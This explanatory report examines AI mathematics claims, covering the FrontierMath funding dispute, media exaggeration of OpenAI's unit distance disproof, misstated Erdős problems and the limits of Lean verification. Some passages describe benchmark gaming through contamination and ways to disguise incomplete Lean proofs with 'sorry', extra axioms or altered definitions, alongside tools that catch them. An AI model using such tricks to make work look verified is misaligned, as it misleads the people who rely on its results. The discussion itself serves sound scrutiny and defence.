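An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 Olympiad had a single very hard one, the sixth. Only two other Olympiad problems since 2000 have been as hard. The models solved the other five problems that year, all of which were easier than ones Google's systems had already solved. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from the 2025 US olympiad, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Any system with an ability between 25 and 50 on this scale would have got the same 35 points.

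In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, not the natural guess of 4,048, and finding it is hard even without proving that no smaller number works. Six of the 630 contestants got full marks. OpenAI's model submitted nothing, and Wei said it had "known" that it had no correct solution.

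Epoch AI admits that the ratings are one person's judgement, but the students' results support them. Chen reports that 45 contestants scored exactly 35 points, so about two-thirds of the gold medallists had the same score as the companies' models. Chen normally feels lucky to solve a problem in the third position within the four and a half hours students get, but had a full solution to this one about an hour after getting up. The problems were still very hard by ordinary standards, and Epoch AI points out that most high-school students couldn't solve even an easy one.

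Epoch AI considered the models' reliability a real achievement. The models had one submission per problem and produced five complete proofs in ordinary language, where no program can check the answer. Whether this is a new ability or a more dependable version of an old one is partly a matter of taste. For a mathematician who wants to use a model's proof without spending a day looking for errors, reliability is most of what matters. Chen was impressed by the progress since 2024 but thought the medal comparison "more distracting than helpful" and advised readers to try the problems.

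### A benchmark that OpenAI had paid for

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of new problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, so a program can check a model's reply and no human marker can be lenient. Outsiders can't see the problems, which keeps them out of training data but also means the public has to trust the people who hold them.

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 on 20 December 2024, its head of research, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2% on the benchmark. He said o3 could get over 25% (the exact figure was 25.2%) "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

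On the same day, Epoch AI first disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI explained the terms only the following month, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to them. By then Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

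According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finishing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else.

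Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the benchmark's sponsor. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. For about six weeks, outsiders could not have known that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would measure, had paid for it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. Epoch AI concedes that it could at least have told them that an AI company was paying, since the contract did not forbid that.

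Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o3. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but told readers that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until Epoch AI had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

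A company that promises not to train on a test can still benefit from it by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Balunovic and colleagues also count this as contamination, along with using the scores to adjust a model's settings. They criticise private benchmarks in general, because outsiders can't verify the scores and the owners can give access to some companies and not others.

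### Why the released o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it within days, and it scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, collects the explanations people offered for the difference from OpenAI's reported score.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used more computing power or better software around the model. It also pointed out that the benchmark had changed. Epoch AI used a version from February 2025 with 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used the November 2024 version, which had 180. In that case, OpenAI's 25% would mean about 45 solved problems and Epoch AI's 10% about 29, on partly different tests.

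The other explanations came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release for a different benchmark, and from Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI. The foundation said that the public o3 "is a different model" that OpenAI had tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark results might differ.

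None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have cheated, and its December chart had included a lower figure close to what Epoch AI later measured. Mark Chen had also said, when he gave the number, that it came from an internal test with aggressive settings. But his comparison was misleading because it set o3's score with a great deal of computing next to other models' scores under ordinary conditions. A fairer comparison would have shown about a fivefold improvement, from 2% to 10%, which was still large.

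The funding is harder to excuse than the aggressive settings. Anyone who saw the score in December could allow for the settings, because Mark Chen mentioned them. He did not mention OpenAI's access to the solutions, and neither did Epoch AI in its announcement that day.

Epoch AI has since been able to check, for a later model, whether OpenAI's access to the problems raised its score. It added a harder set of 48 problems, called Tier 4, and kept the solutions to 20 of them from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that it did not. If access had raised the score, the model should have solved a larger share of the 28. The sample is small and one set may have been easier, but this is the best direct evidence available, and it counts against the suspicion that OpenAI was gaming the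 benchmark. It can't rule out that access helped o3 a year earlier.

The test also had faults that nobody was arguing about at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes made in a second version, released in June 2026, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these were about 42% of the whole benchmark. Some models may have lost points for correct answers, so the early scores could have been too low as well as too high, even if companies reported them honestly.

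FrontierMath scores no longer separate the best models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4 in Epoch AI's own test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98%.

Epoch AI built its next test differently, using 68 open Erdős problems that have no known solutions for a sponsor to see in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that models have to prove or disprove each problem in Lean within a fixed budget, so a company can't raise its score by spending more.

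## How does a company's claim become a headline?

Reporters can copy a test score without changing it, but people reword the description of a solved problem as they pass it on. Typically a researcher gets a result and tells colleagues, the company describes it in a blog post or on X, reporters write stories from that description, and other websites rewrite the stories. Almost everyone involved benefits from a striking version, and each retelling leaves less room for qualifications.

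Researchers have measured this drift most carefully in health news, because they can compare each story with the scientific paper behind it.

### Press releases about health research

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health-related studies, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 news stories with the original journal articles. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. Some texts gave readers stronger advice than the article did. Others claimed a cause where the study had found only a correlation. For example, if a study found that stressed people drank more wine, a story might say that wine causes stress. Others applied findings from animals or cells to people.

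| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories with it, after a careful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When the university's press release was careful, more than 80% of the news stories were careful too. Time pressure in newsrooms probably explains much of this. According to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, editors expect reporters to write more in less time, so science reporters routinely reuse material from press releases, often without enough checking.

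Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggeration in press releases wins more coverage, which is presumably why press officers do it. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of those without. The gap was also about seven points for the other two kinds of exaggeration, and each of the three gaps was small enough to be chance. Caveats did not seem to reduce coverage either. Among releases about correlational studies, 69% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, though few releases had one.

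This study is correlational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. But the gap between 10% and 86% is very large. Press offices also seem able to change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causal claims less often after the earlier research.

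An AI company's blog post serves the same purpose as a university press release, and reporters read it under the same deadlines, so they probably copy its overstatements too. The British universities were describing journal articles that referees had already read, whereas a company may announce a result before there is any paper to compare the announcement with. Unlike the universities, the company also sells the product it is writing about. But mathematicians can often establish within days whether a proof is correct, which nobody can do for a study of wine and stress. Exaggeration about a correct proof therefore tends to concern how important the problem was, how new the answer is, or how much the model did alone.

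On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The announcement is a good case to follow from start to finish because the people who checked the proof published their opinions of it the same day.

### What the model had found

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. A large square grid gives about two pairs per point.

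Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a step of three spaces across and four up is exactly one unit long, because 3² + 4² = 5², and so is a step of five spaces straight across. Counting every direction, there are 12 such steps, so a large grid has about six pairs one unit apart per point. Finer grids allow more. With the best spacing, the number of pairs per point grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could grow essentially faster than this.

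The model found a family of arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works. The improvement concerns growth as *n* becomes very large. With Sawin's value, the formula guarantees two pairs per point only beyond roughly 3 × 10^21 points, far more than a person could draw.

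The construction comes from algebraic number theory. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with number systems whose numbers need more than two coordinates and so form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. It then projected the lattice points in a limited region onto the plane so that a great many pairs of points are exactly one unit apart.

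*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, explains why people had missed this. The obvious way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one larger number system and let the region grow. Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this gives Erdős's old count whichever system you pick, so there is no hint that larger systems would help. The model instead kept the region's size fixed and let the number systems grow. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once tried to build a counterexample and made no progress. He had thought of letting the systems grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

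Erdős had offered $500 for proving or disproving his conjecture, so Bloom counts this as a solved $500 problem. But Erdős's 1946 question was still open. In 1984 three mathematicians proved that the number of pairs cannot grow faster than *n*^(4/3), so on the day of the announcement the true exponent could have been anywhere between 1.014 and 1.333.

### From the model to OpenAI's blog

According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had done the October literature search, verified the proof. OpenAI then privately contacted outside mathematicians. Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto because he knew the number theory involved.

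The first misunderstanding happened at this stage, between two experts. When Sébastien Bubeck told Tim Gowers the news on a video call, Gowers thought that the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his world view, because if AI could find a proof like that, it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". An email the next morning corrected him, "which came as a big relief". Gowers thought that a proof would have needed a major new idea, while a computer might conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. It is not surprising that newspapers make little of the difference, when a Fields medallist got it wrong after talking to one of OpenAI's leading researchers.

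OpenAI published the result about two weeks after the model found it, which left time for the checking that Weil had skipped in October. The technical paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author, which suits a company that wants to show what its model did alone. That impression is fair for the mathematics, but Alon and colleagues note that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the write-up.

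OpenAI (2026) went beyond the theorem in the blog post, arguing that a model that can keep a long argument coherent should also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, and eventually in automating research. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University similarly told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in mathematics because people see the combination of machine learning's insights and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

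A mathematical result can also bring a company more immediate rewards, such as publicity for its products. In July OpenAI timed its proof of another old conjecture to the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found it, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In August it opened *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) by mentioning that it was giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to ChatGPT.

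A company doesn't need a blog post to reach a large audience. That same July, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge announced on X that a Claude model had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomials. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 20 million views, about 200 times as many as Bubeck's in October 2025. Other people had verified this result by the next morning. If it had been wrong, a correction would have had to reach many of the people who saw the post.

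### From the blog to the news

OpenAI worded its main claim carefully, calling the result the first time AI had autonomously solved a "prominent open problem, central to a subfield of mathematics". Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* quoted the sentence in full but later summarised it as the first time that AI had "autonomously solved an open problem in a field". Without "prominent" and "central", the claim is false, because models had already solved several minor Erdős problems with little human help. Weil's October post had made the same mistake.

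Other stories were vague about what the model was. Nature's *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge* (2026) credited a "chatbot" that needed only a single prompt, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also used the word "chatbot". Readers would naturally have thought of ChatGPT, which they could try themselves, but this model was internal to OpenAI. The successful run did use a single prompt, but OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its post did not report the results on the rest.

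After its first few paragraphs, the Scientific American story included several qualifications that its headline omitted. Litt said the model "got lucky" in finding a problem where experts had missed something. Bubeck said it "did not invent something fundamentally new". The magazine also reported that outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output.

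The same story also overstated AI's limits, reporting as fact that groundbreaking new ideas "remain beyond the reach of current LLMs". One counterexample can't show that, and the experts disagreed. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, wrote that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas", and Gowers doubted that anyone could now identify something mathematicians do that AI in principle cannot. Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and call it obvious.

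Sites that rewrite other sites' stories vary in accuracy. Financial Radars' *OpenAI Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) relied on reports by Interesting Engineering and TechCrunch, but it kept the most useful piece of context, that a similar claim had failed seven months earlier and this one had not. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Claims Its Model Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* told readers that nobody had independently verified the proof, because there was no peer-reviewed paper. This was wrong, since the companion paper had come out with the announcement, and its nine authors had checked the argument and simplified it.

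The technology site BGR covered the result on 3 November, more than five months late, but still used "just" in its headline, *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Garland, 2026). The page's hidden data lists the source of the idea as "SEO Keyword Tools", meaning software that shows what people type into search engines. In its summary of the article, the site advises readers to ask for proof when AI companies announce breakthroughs.

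Commentators need disagreement and may create it where there is little. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* asked whether the result was a true breakthrough or "just an overhyped sleight of hand". None of the nine mathematicians had written anything close to the second view.

Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, made a more serious criticism in remarks to the New York Times that Smithsonian Magazine repeated. He said that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or the computing power it had used. Outsiders did lack much of what they would need to judge the model, but "nothing" was too strong. Live Science reported that the successful prompt was in the technical paper, and OpenAI had also published the model's success rates on this problem with different amounts of computing.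 Smithsonian Magazine's own headline, unusually for this story, credited mathematicians with having "used" AI to find the solution, although the mathematicians at OpenAI had supplied the problem and not the idea.

### The wordings compared

Three of the headlines can be set beside OpenAI's wording and the views of the people who checked the proof.

| Who | Wording | The nine mathematicians on the same point |
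|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, title | "disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry" | Alon: arguably the best-known problem in the field |
| OpenAI, text | "solved autonomously by AI" | Gowers: "no human intervention" after the model had the problem. Bloom: people then "significantly improved" the proof |
| Scientific American | "AI's biggest math breakthrough yet" | Gowers: no earlier AI proof "has come close" |
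| Nature | "AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge" | Alon: "an outstanding achievement". Bloom: less surprising once he knew it was a counterexample |
| Live Science | "solved an 80-year-old math problem" | Bloom: a $500 Erdős problem, solved. Alon: the best upper bound is still *n*^(4/3) |

Everyone accepted that the proof was correct, that the model had found it without mathematical help, and that the problem mattered. Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, before the announcement, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. The loosest word in OpenAI's main claim is "solved", which is accurate for the question that carried the prize but not for the one Erdős first asked. By the definition of hype used for Weil's post, the claim was not hype.

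OpenAI's post quotes a passage in which Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught us something about discrete geometry. The quotation stops just before his next paragraph, which begins "On the other hand" and says that some people in the area may be disappointed by "how little this tells us", because the proof brings no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the model's. She added that without the model they would have had no particular reason to look. OpenAI linked to the companion paper, so anyone could read these remarks, but they were unlikely to make headlines.

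### The case for announcing quickly

Within days of the release of OpenAI's proof, according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians were using related techniques to solve other important problems. Bloom and three colleagues later disproved a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which holds that if you add and multiply the members of a set of numbers in pairs, you must get a large number of different sums or of different products. They found a set of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than expected. If OpenAI had held the proof back until a journal accepted it, this work might have started a year or more later. But these mathematicians needed only the proof and the companion paper, which OpenAI could have published without any claims about medicine or automated research. The value of speed is a reason to release results early, but it has little bearing on how to advertise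 them.

Bringing in outside experts partly addresses the worry about companies judging their own work. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that the claim "did not rest on the company's word", which is right about correctness. OpenAI chose the nine experts, but their comments were not all favourable. Wood criticised the model's paper for leaving out closely related earlier work. Victor Wang asked whether the researchers behind such work had ever expected an AI to use it for headline results with "significant ensuing financial implications". In July Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, which could make a reader discount his praise, though Gowers and Alon had been just as enthusiastic.

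The arrangement may not work for every result. Wang wrote that checking went smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail. In October, when Slashdot published *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company was releasing results by the hundred, and it could hardly have found nine leading mathematicians to write about each one.

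Specialist reporting later adds what the first headlines leave out. Nineteen days after the announcement, Hulick (2026) reported in the Science News article *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result was correct and that it challenged how mathematicians check proofs and give credit. Quanta Magazine, which is supported by the Simons Foundation, a charity, and now runs a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, published its long account in August. It explained that the result "wasn't definitive" and that mathematicians had substantially improved on it within weeks, and it described the Erdős problems as having become "a series of PR coups" for technology companies. But it wrongly described the conjecture as being about "how many evenly spaced points can be placed on a plane". That number has no limit, and Erdős was asking about pairs of points.

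## Does a correct proof settle the question that was asked?

Quanta Magazine's phrase "evenly spaced points" turned Erdős's question into a different one with a useless answer. Mathematicians misstate problems too, and Erdős sometimes misstated his own. A proof settles only the statement it proves, so if someone changes a question from Erdős's papers before giving it to a model, the model can answer the changed version correctly and leave the original open.

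### How a question changes

Some questions have more than one valid reading. Problem 741 asks whether a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts whose own pairwise sums both have positive density. The density of a set is the value that its share of the numbers from 1 to *N* approaches as *N* grows, but for some sets that share never settles. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999 and 9% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging. Mathematicians therefore also use an upper density, the highest level the share keeps returning to, and a lower density, the lowest. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a Google DeepMind agent showed that the answer is no for ordinary density and yes for upper density. The question is still open for lower density.

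Other questions leave out a condition that their author took for granted. Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* has infinitely many values that are "(*k*−2)-power-free", meaning that no prime's (*k*−2)th power divides them. If *k* is 3, those values can have no prime factors, so they must be 1 or −1. A polynomial of degree 3 takes those values only a few times, so the answer is trivially no. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's library of research problems written in Lean, reports that people noticed the missing conditions when they tried to write the question in Lean. The new wording requires *k* to be above 3 and adds two other conditions.

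*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) states the problem as how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. If *a* = *n*, both products equal *n*!*b*! and *a* + *b* − *n* equals *b*, which can be any size, so the question is interesting only if the wording rules out such choices. Two young enthusiasts solved a version of the problem with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Tao noted afterwards that the AI solution was the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original formulation was poor and allowed unwanted "trivial" solutions.

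### From 700 problems to four

Google DeepMind learned how common such cases are by running an agent, Aletheia, on every problem that Bloom's site then listed as open. The agent used the company's Gemini Deep Think model and ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. Feng and colleagues published the results in January and, on Tao's advice, reported the number of failures as well as successes.

| Stage | Number left | Who made the cut |
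|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | |
| Answers that might be correct | 212 | the agent's own checker |
| Answers that could be graded right or wrong | 200 | mathematicians |
| Correct proofs of some statement | 63 | mathematicians |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | specialists |
| Answers that seemed new | 4 | specialists, after searching the literature |

The team had too few experts to read 700 solutions, so it first used a part of the agent that judges proofs in ordinary language to discard 488 of them. Some of the discarded solutions may have been correct. Twelve of the remaining answers were ambiguous, often because the question was open-ended.

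The graders then found fundamental flaws in 137 of the other 200 answers, all of which the agent's checker had let through. They forgave small errors and omissions that were easy to repair, but they did not always agree on what counted as small. Problem 1051 asks whether the sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, … grow fast enough. Aletheia's proof justified one important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". Four of five mathematicians accepted this, and the fifth marked the proof wrong. They argued but did not agree, and the paper used an answer from another run.

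Fifty of the 63 correct proofs answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. In some cases the website or Erdős himself had left something out, which made the problem too easy. More often the agent had picked the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. For example, "convolution", a way of combining two functions, has an additive and a multiplicative (Dirichlet) form, and a theorem about one need not apply to the other. If both functions always equal 1, the additive form gives 5 at the number 6, because there are five ways to write 6 as an ordered sum of two positive whole numbers. The Dirichlet form gives 4, because there are four ways to write 6 as an ordered product of two such numbers.

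For nine of the 13 meaningful answers, someone had already published a solution. Of the four that seemed new, two settled only one part of a problem with several parts, and another followed immediately from published results. The team's experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

Feng and colleagues did not expect the last stage, searching the literature for earlier solutions, to be the longest and hardest, but it was. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five by the time the paper came out, and to four in a revision on 5 February. Every drop came from something in the literature, and none from an error in a proof. A grader can check a whole proof because all of it is on the page, but a literature search has no definite end. The team thinks it plausible that people found even the remaining four solutions years ago and never published them because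 they seemed too minor.

With less care, the company could have announced proofs for 63 problems listed as open, six times the number in Weil's post, and all of them would have passed a check for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against reading even the figure of 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers the agent found in print and many of the 700 may not have been open.

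### Problem 75

Feng and colleagues describe one of their cases in an appendix because the mistake was so hard to spot. Problem 75 asks for a network that needs ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the next infinity after that of the whole numbers) if linked points must have different colours. Every large group of *n* points in the network must also contain almost *n* points with no links among themselves (more precisely, more than *n*^(1−ε) for any small ε). Aletheia gave a correct answer based on a 2020 theorem.

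Erdős had also asked for a stronger version, in which the unlinked points make up at least a fixed share of every group. Another of the company's internal models answered that one too, with a simple network. Each point is a pair of labels (*x*, *y*) from an ordered collection, with *x* before *y*, and the links join (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). Suppose we toss a coin for each label and, from any group of *n* points, keep those whose first label came up heads and whose second came up tails. No two of these can be linked, because the label they share would have to be both heads and tails. Each point has a one in four chance of being kept, so some set of tosses must keep at least a quarter of the group.

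But this network needs ℵ₁ colours only if it has more than ℵ₁ points, and Erdős wanted a network with exactly ℵ₁. He included that condition in a 1982 paper and a 1995 paper but left it out of another 1995 paper, from which Bloom's site accurately copied the question. The team learned of this only by consulting outside experts. The 1982 paper also already contained the argument for the easier question, and the team could not tell from the logs whether the model had worked it out or reproduced it.

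### What Lean certifies

Kevin Barreto, one of the two enthusiasts who solved problem 728, also co-authored the DeepMind study. He had pushed to have the agent's solutions translated into Lean. In the Lean community's discussion of the study, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), he wrote that his colleagues rejected the idea because verifying that the statements were right would take too much effort. Joseph Myers, another participant, replied to the paper's doubts about Lean that it could help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, but would help much less in deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

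Lean's reference manual makes the same distinction. When Lean accepts a proof, the statement as written follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and everything it imports. The manual warns that this does not establish "whether it is the intended statement".

There are several ways to make an incomplete Lean proof look complete to a casual reader. The simplest is to leave a gap. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and a theorem that relies on it will still show the usual tick marks. Another way is to add an axiom. For example, someone could declare Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean would accept the proof because the conjecture follows from itself. A short command exposes both tricks by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof uses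 at most three standard ones.

Changing a definition is harder to notice. If a file defined a prime as any whole number above 1, Goldbach's conjecture would be trivial, since every even number above 2 is 2 plus another such number. The list of axioms would still look normal. Lean's developers provide a tool called Comparator to catch such changes. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statement, and Comparator accepts a proof only if its statement and every definition the statement depends on match that file exactly. The manual recommends the tool for any proof that might be deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

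The remaining errors are those in the trusted file itself. A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not match the meaning of the original problem, and it can be very hard to spot. In Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a line that looks exactly like the formula in a paper can mean something else. *Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations in DeepMind's library, which now holds 7,559 statements. At least 83% of these errors arose in the translation into Lean, and the rest came from gaps or mistakes in the original text.

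The maintainers also rechecked a fixed set of 100 statements that they use for testing models and found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a model could get credit for proving less than it should. An error rate like that hardly affects an average score, but it matters a great deal when a company announces a single proof. A model may prove a statement by any available route, including one opened by a typing mistake. DeepMind makes use of this by regularly running its prover AlphaProof on the library, and the resulting proofs mostly reveal misformalisations.

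### Problem 124

At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who had worked on several Erdős problems with AI, gave problem 124 to Aristotle, a system made by the start-up Harmonic. Aristotle returned a complete Lean proof within hours. Vlad Tenev, Harmonic's co-founder, announced on X that Aristotle had solved the problem by itself, and that the problem came from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues and had been open for nearly 30 years.

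The problem starts with a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. Each has a list of powers beginning with 1, so 3 gives 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 4 gives 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 7 gives 1, 7, 49 and so on. The question is whether you can make every large enough number by adding entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each starting number *d*, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

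The proof is short. For any entry *x*, the smaller entries in the list for *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Over all the lists, the smaller entries therefore add up to at least *x* − 1. So when the entries are put in order of size, each one is at most 1 more than the total of those before it. Each new entry then extends the range of numbers you can make without leaving a gap, so you can make every positive whole number.

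The 1996 paper asked the harder question of whether you can still make all but finitely many numbers when the lists start later, without the 1s and possibly without more of the small powers. With 3, 4 and 7, the smallest entry is then at least 3, so you cannot make 1 or 2 and the argument fails at the start. Erdős repeated the problem in two collections in 1997 without the condition that made it hard, and Aristotle solved that easier version.

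Lean users discussed the news in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). About 40 minutes after the thread opened, Kevin Buzzard asked someone to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied within two and a half hours. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one place, but compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem. He doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it in those 30 years, and said that he had just typed it into the site and moved on. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem, not "the" version.

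| | Tenev's announcement | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | yes | yes |
| Did the system work alone? | yes | nobody disputed it |
| Which question did it answer? | the one in the 1996 paper | an easier one from 1997 |
| How hard was it? | open for nearly 30 years | competition level, and probably nobody had tried |

The announcement was hype on the last two points, because the proof does not answer the question in the paper that the announcement cited. Bloom guessed that the easy version might already have appeared in a competition, and so in the training data. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, and he took this as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. He also allowed that Erdős might have known the argument and miswritten the problem in 1997. The Lean statement included an unintended extra condition, which did no harm because the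 proof never used it.

Harmonic later claimed on its news page that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems, which had been unsolved for decades". The mathematical physicist John Baez counted three and pointed out that one of the proofs, for problem 480, was trivial and relied on a formalisation error.

Larger companies have had the same trouble counting solved problems. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had autonomously resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems", as Quanta Magazine reported. The nine were formal statements, and several belonged to the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven problems behind them and consider four unambiguously settled. The other three include problem 741, with its three kinds of density, and problem 138, of which the agent resolved only a variant.

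### When the statement is right

Lean can still be trusted on the point it does check, where human readers are less reliable. Buzzard writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he turned to Lean nine years ago because he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. A referee has to decide which steps are routine, and the argument over problem 1051 shows that five competent people can disagree about a single phrase. Lean doesn't accept a step because it is "standard"; the file must contain the theorem or the proof fails. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a complete formal proof, in 8,513 lines, of a paper that extends the 1051 result. The graders could still disagree about whether Aletheia's original text was rigorous enough, but not about whether the theorem is true.

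The checker can have bugs. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 25 July 2026 someone published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a simple arithmetic rule. Lean accepted the disproof because of an error in its core. The developers received a report three days later and issued a fix an hour after that. Lean (2026) acknowledged that Comparator could not be relied on to stop such a proof, though one independently written checker did not have the same error. A sceptic can fairly ask whether a proof has passed several checkers. Once it has, anyone who still doubts its correctness needs to find a fault, and the code is available to inspect.

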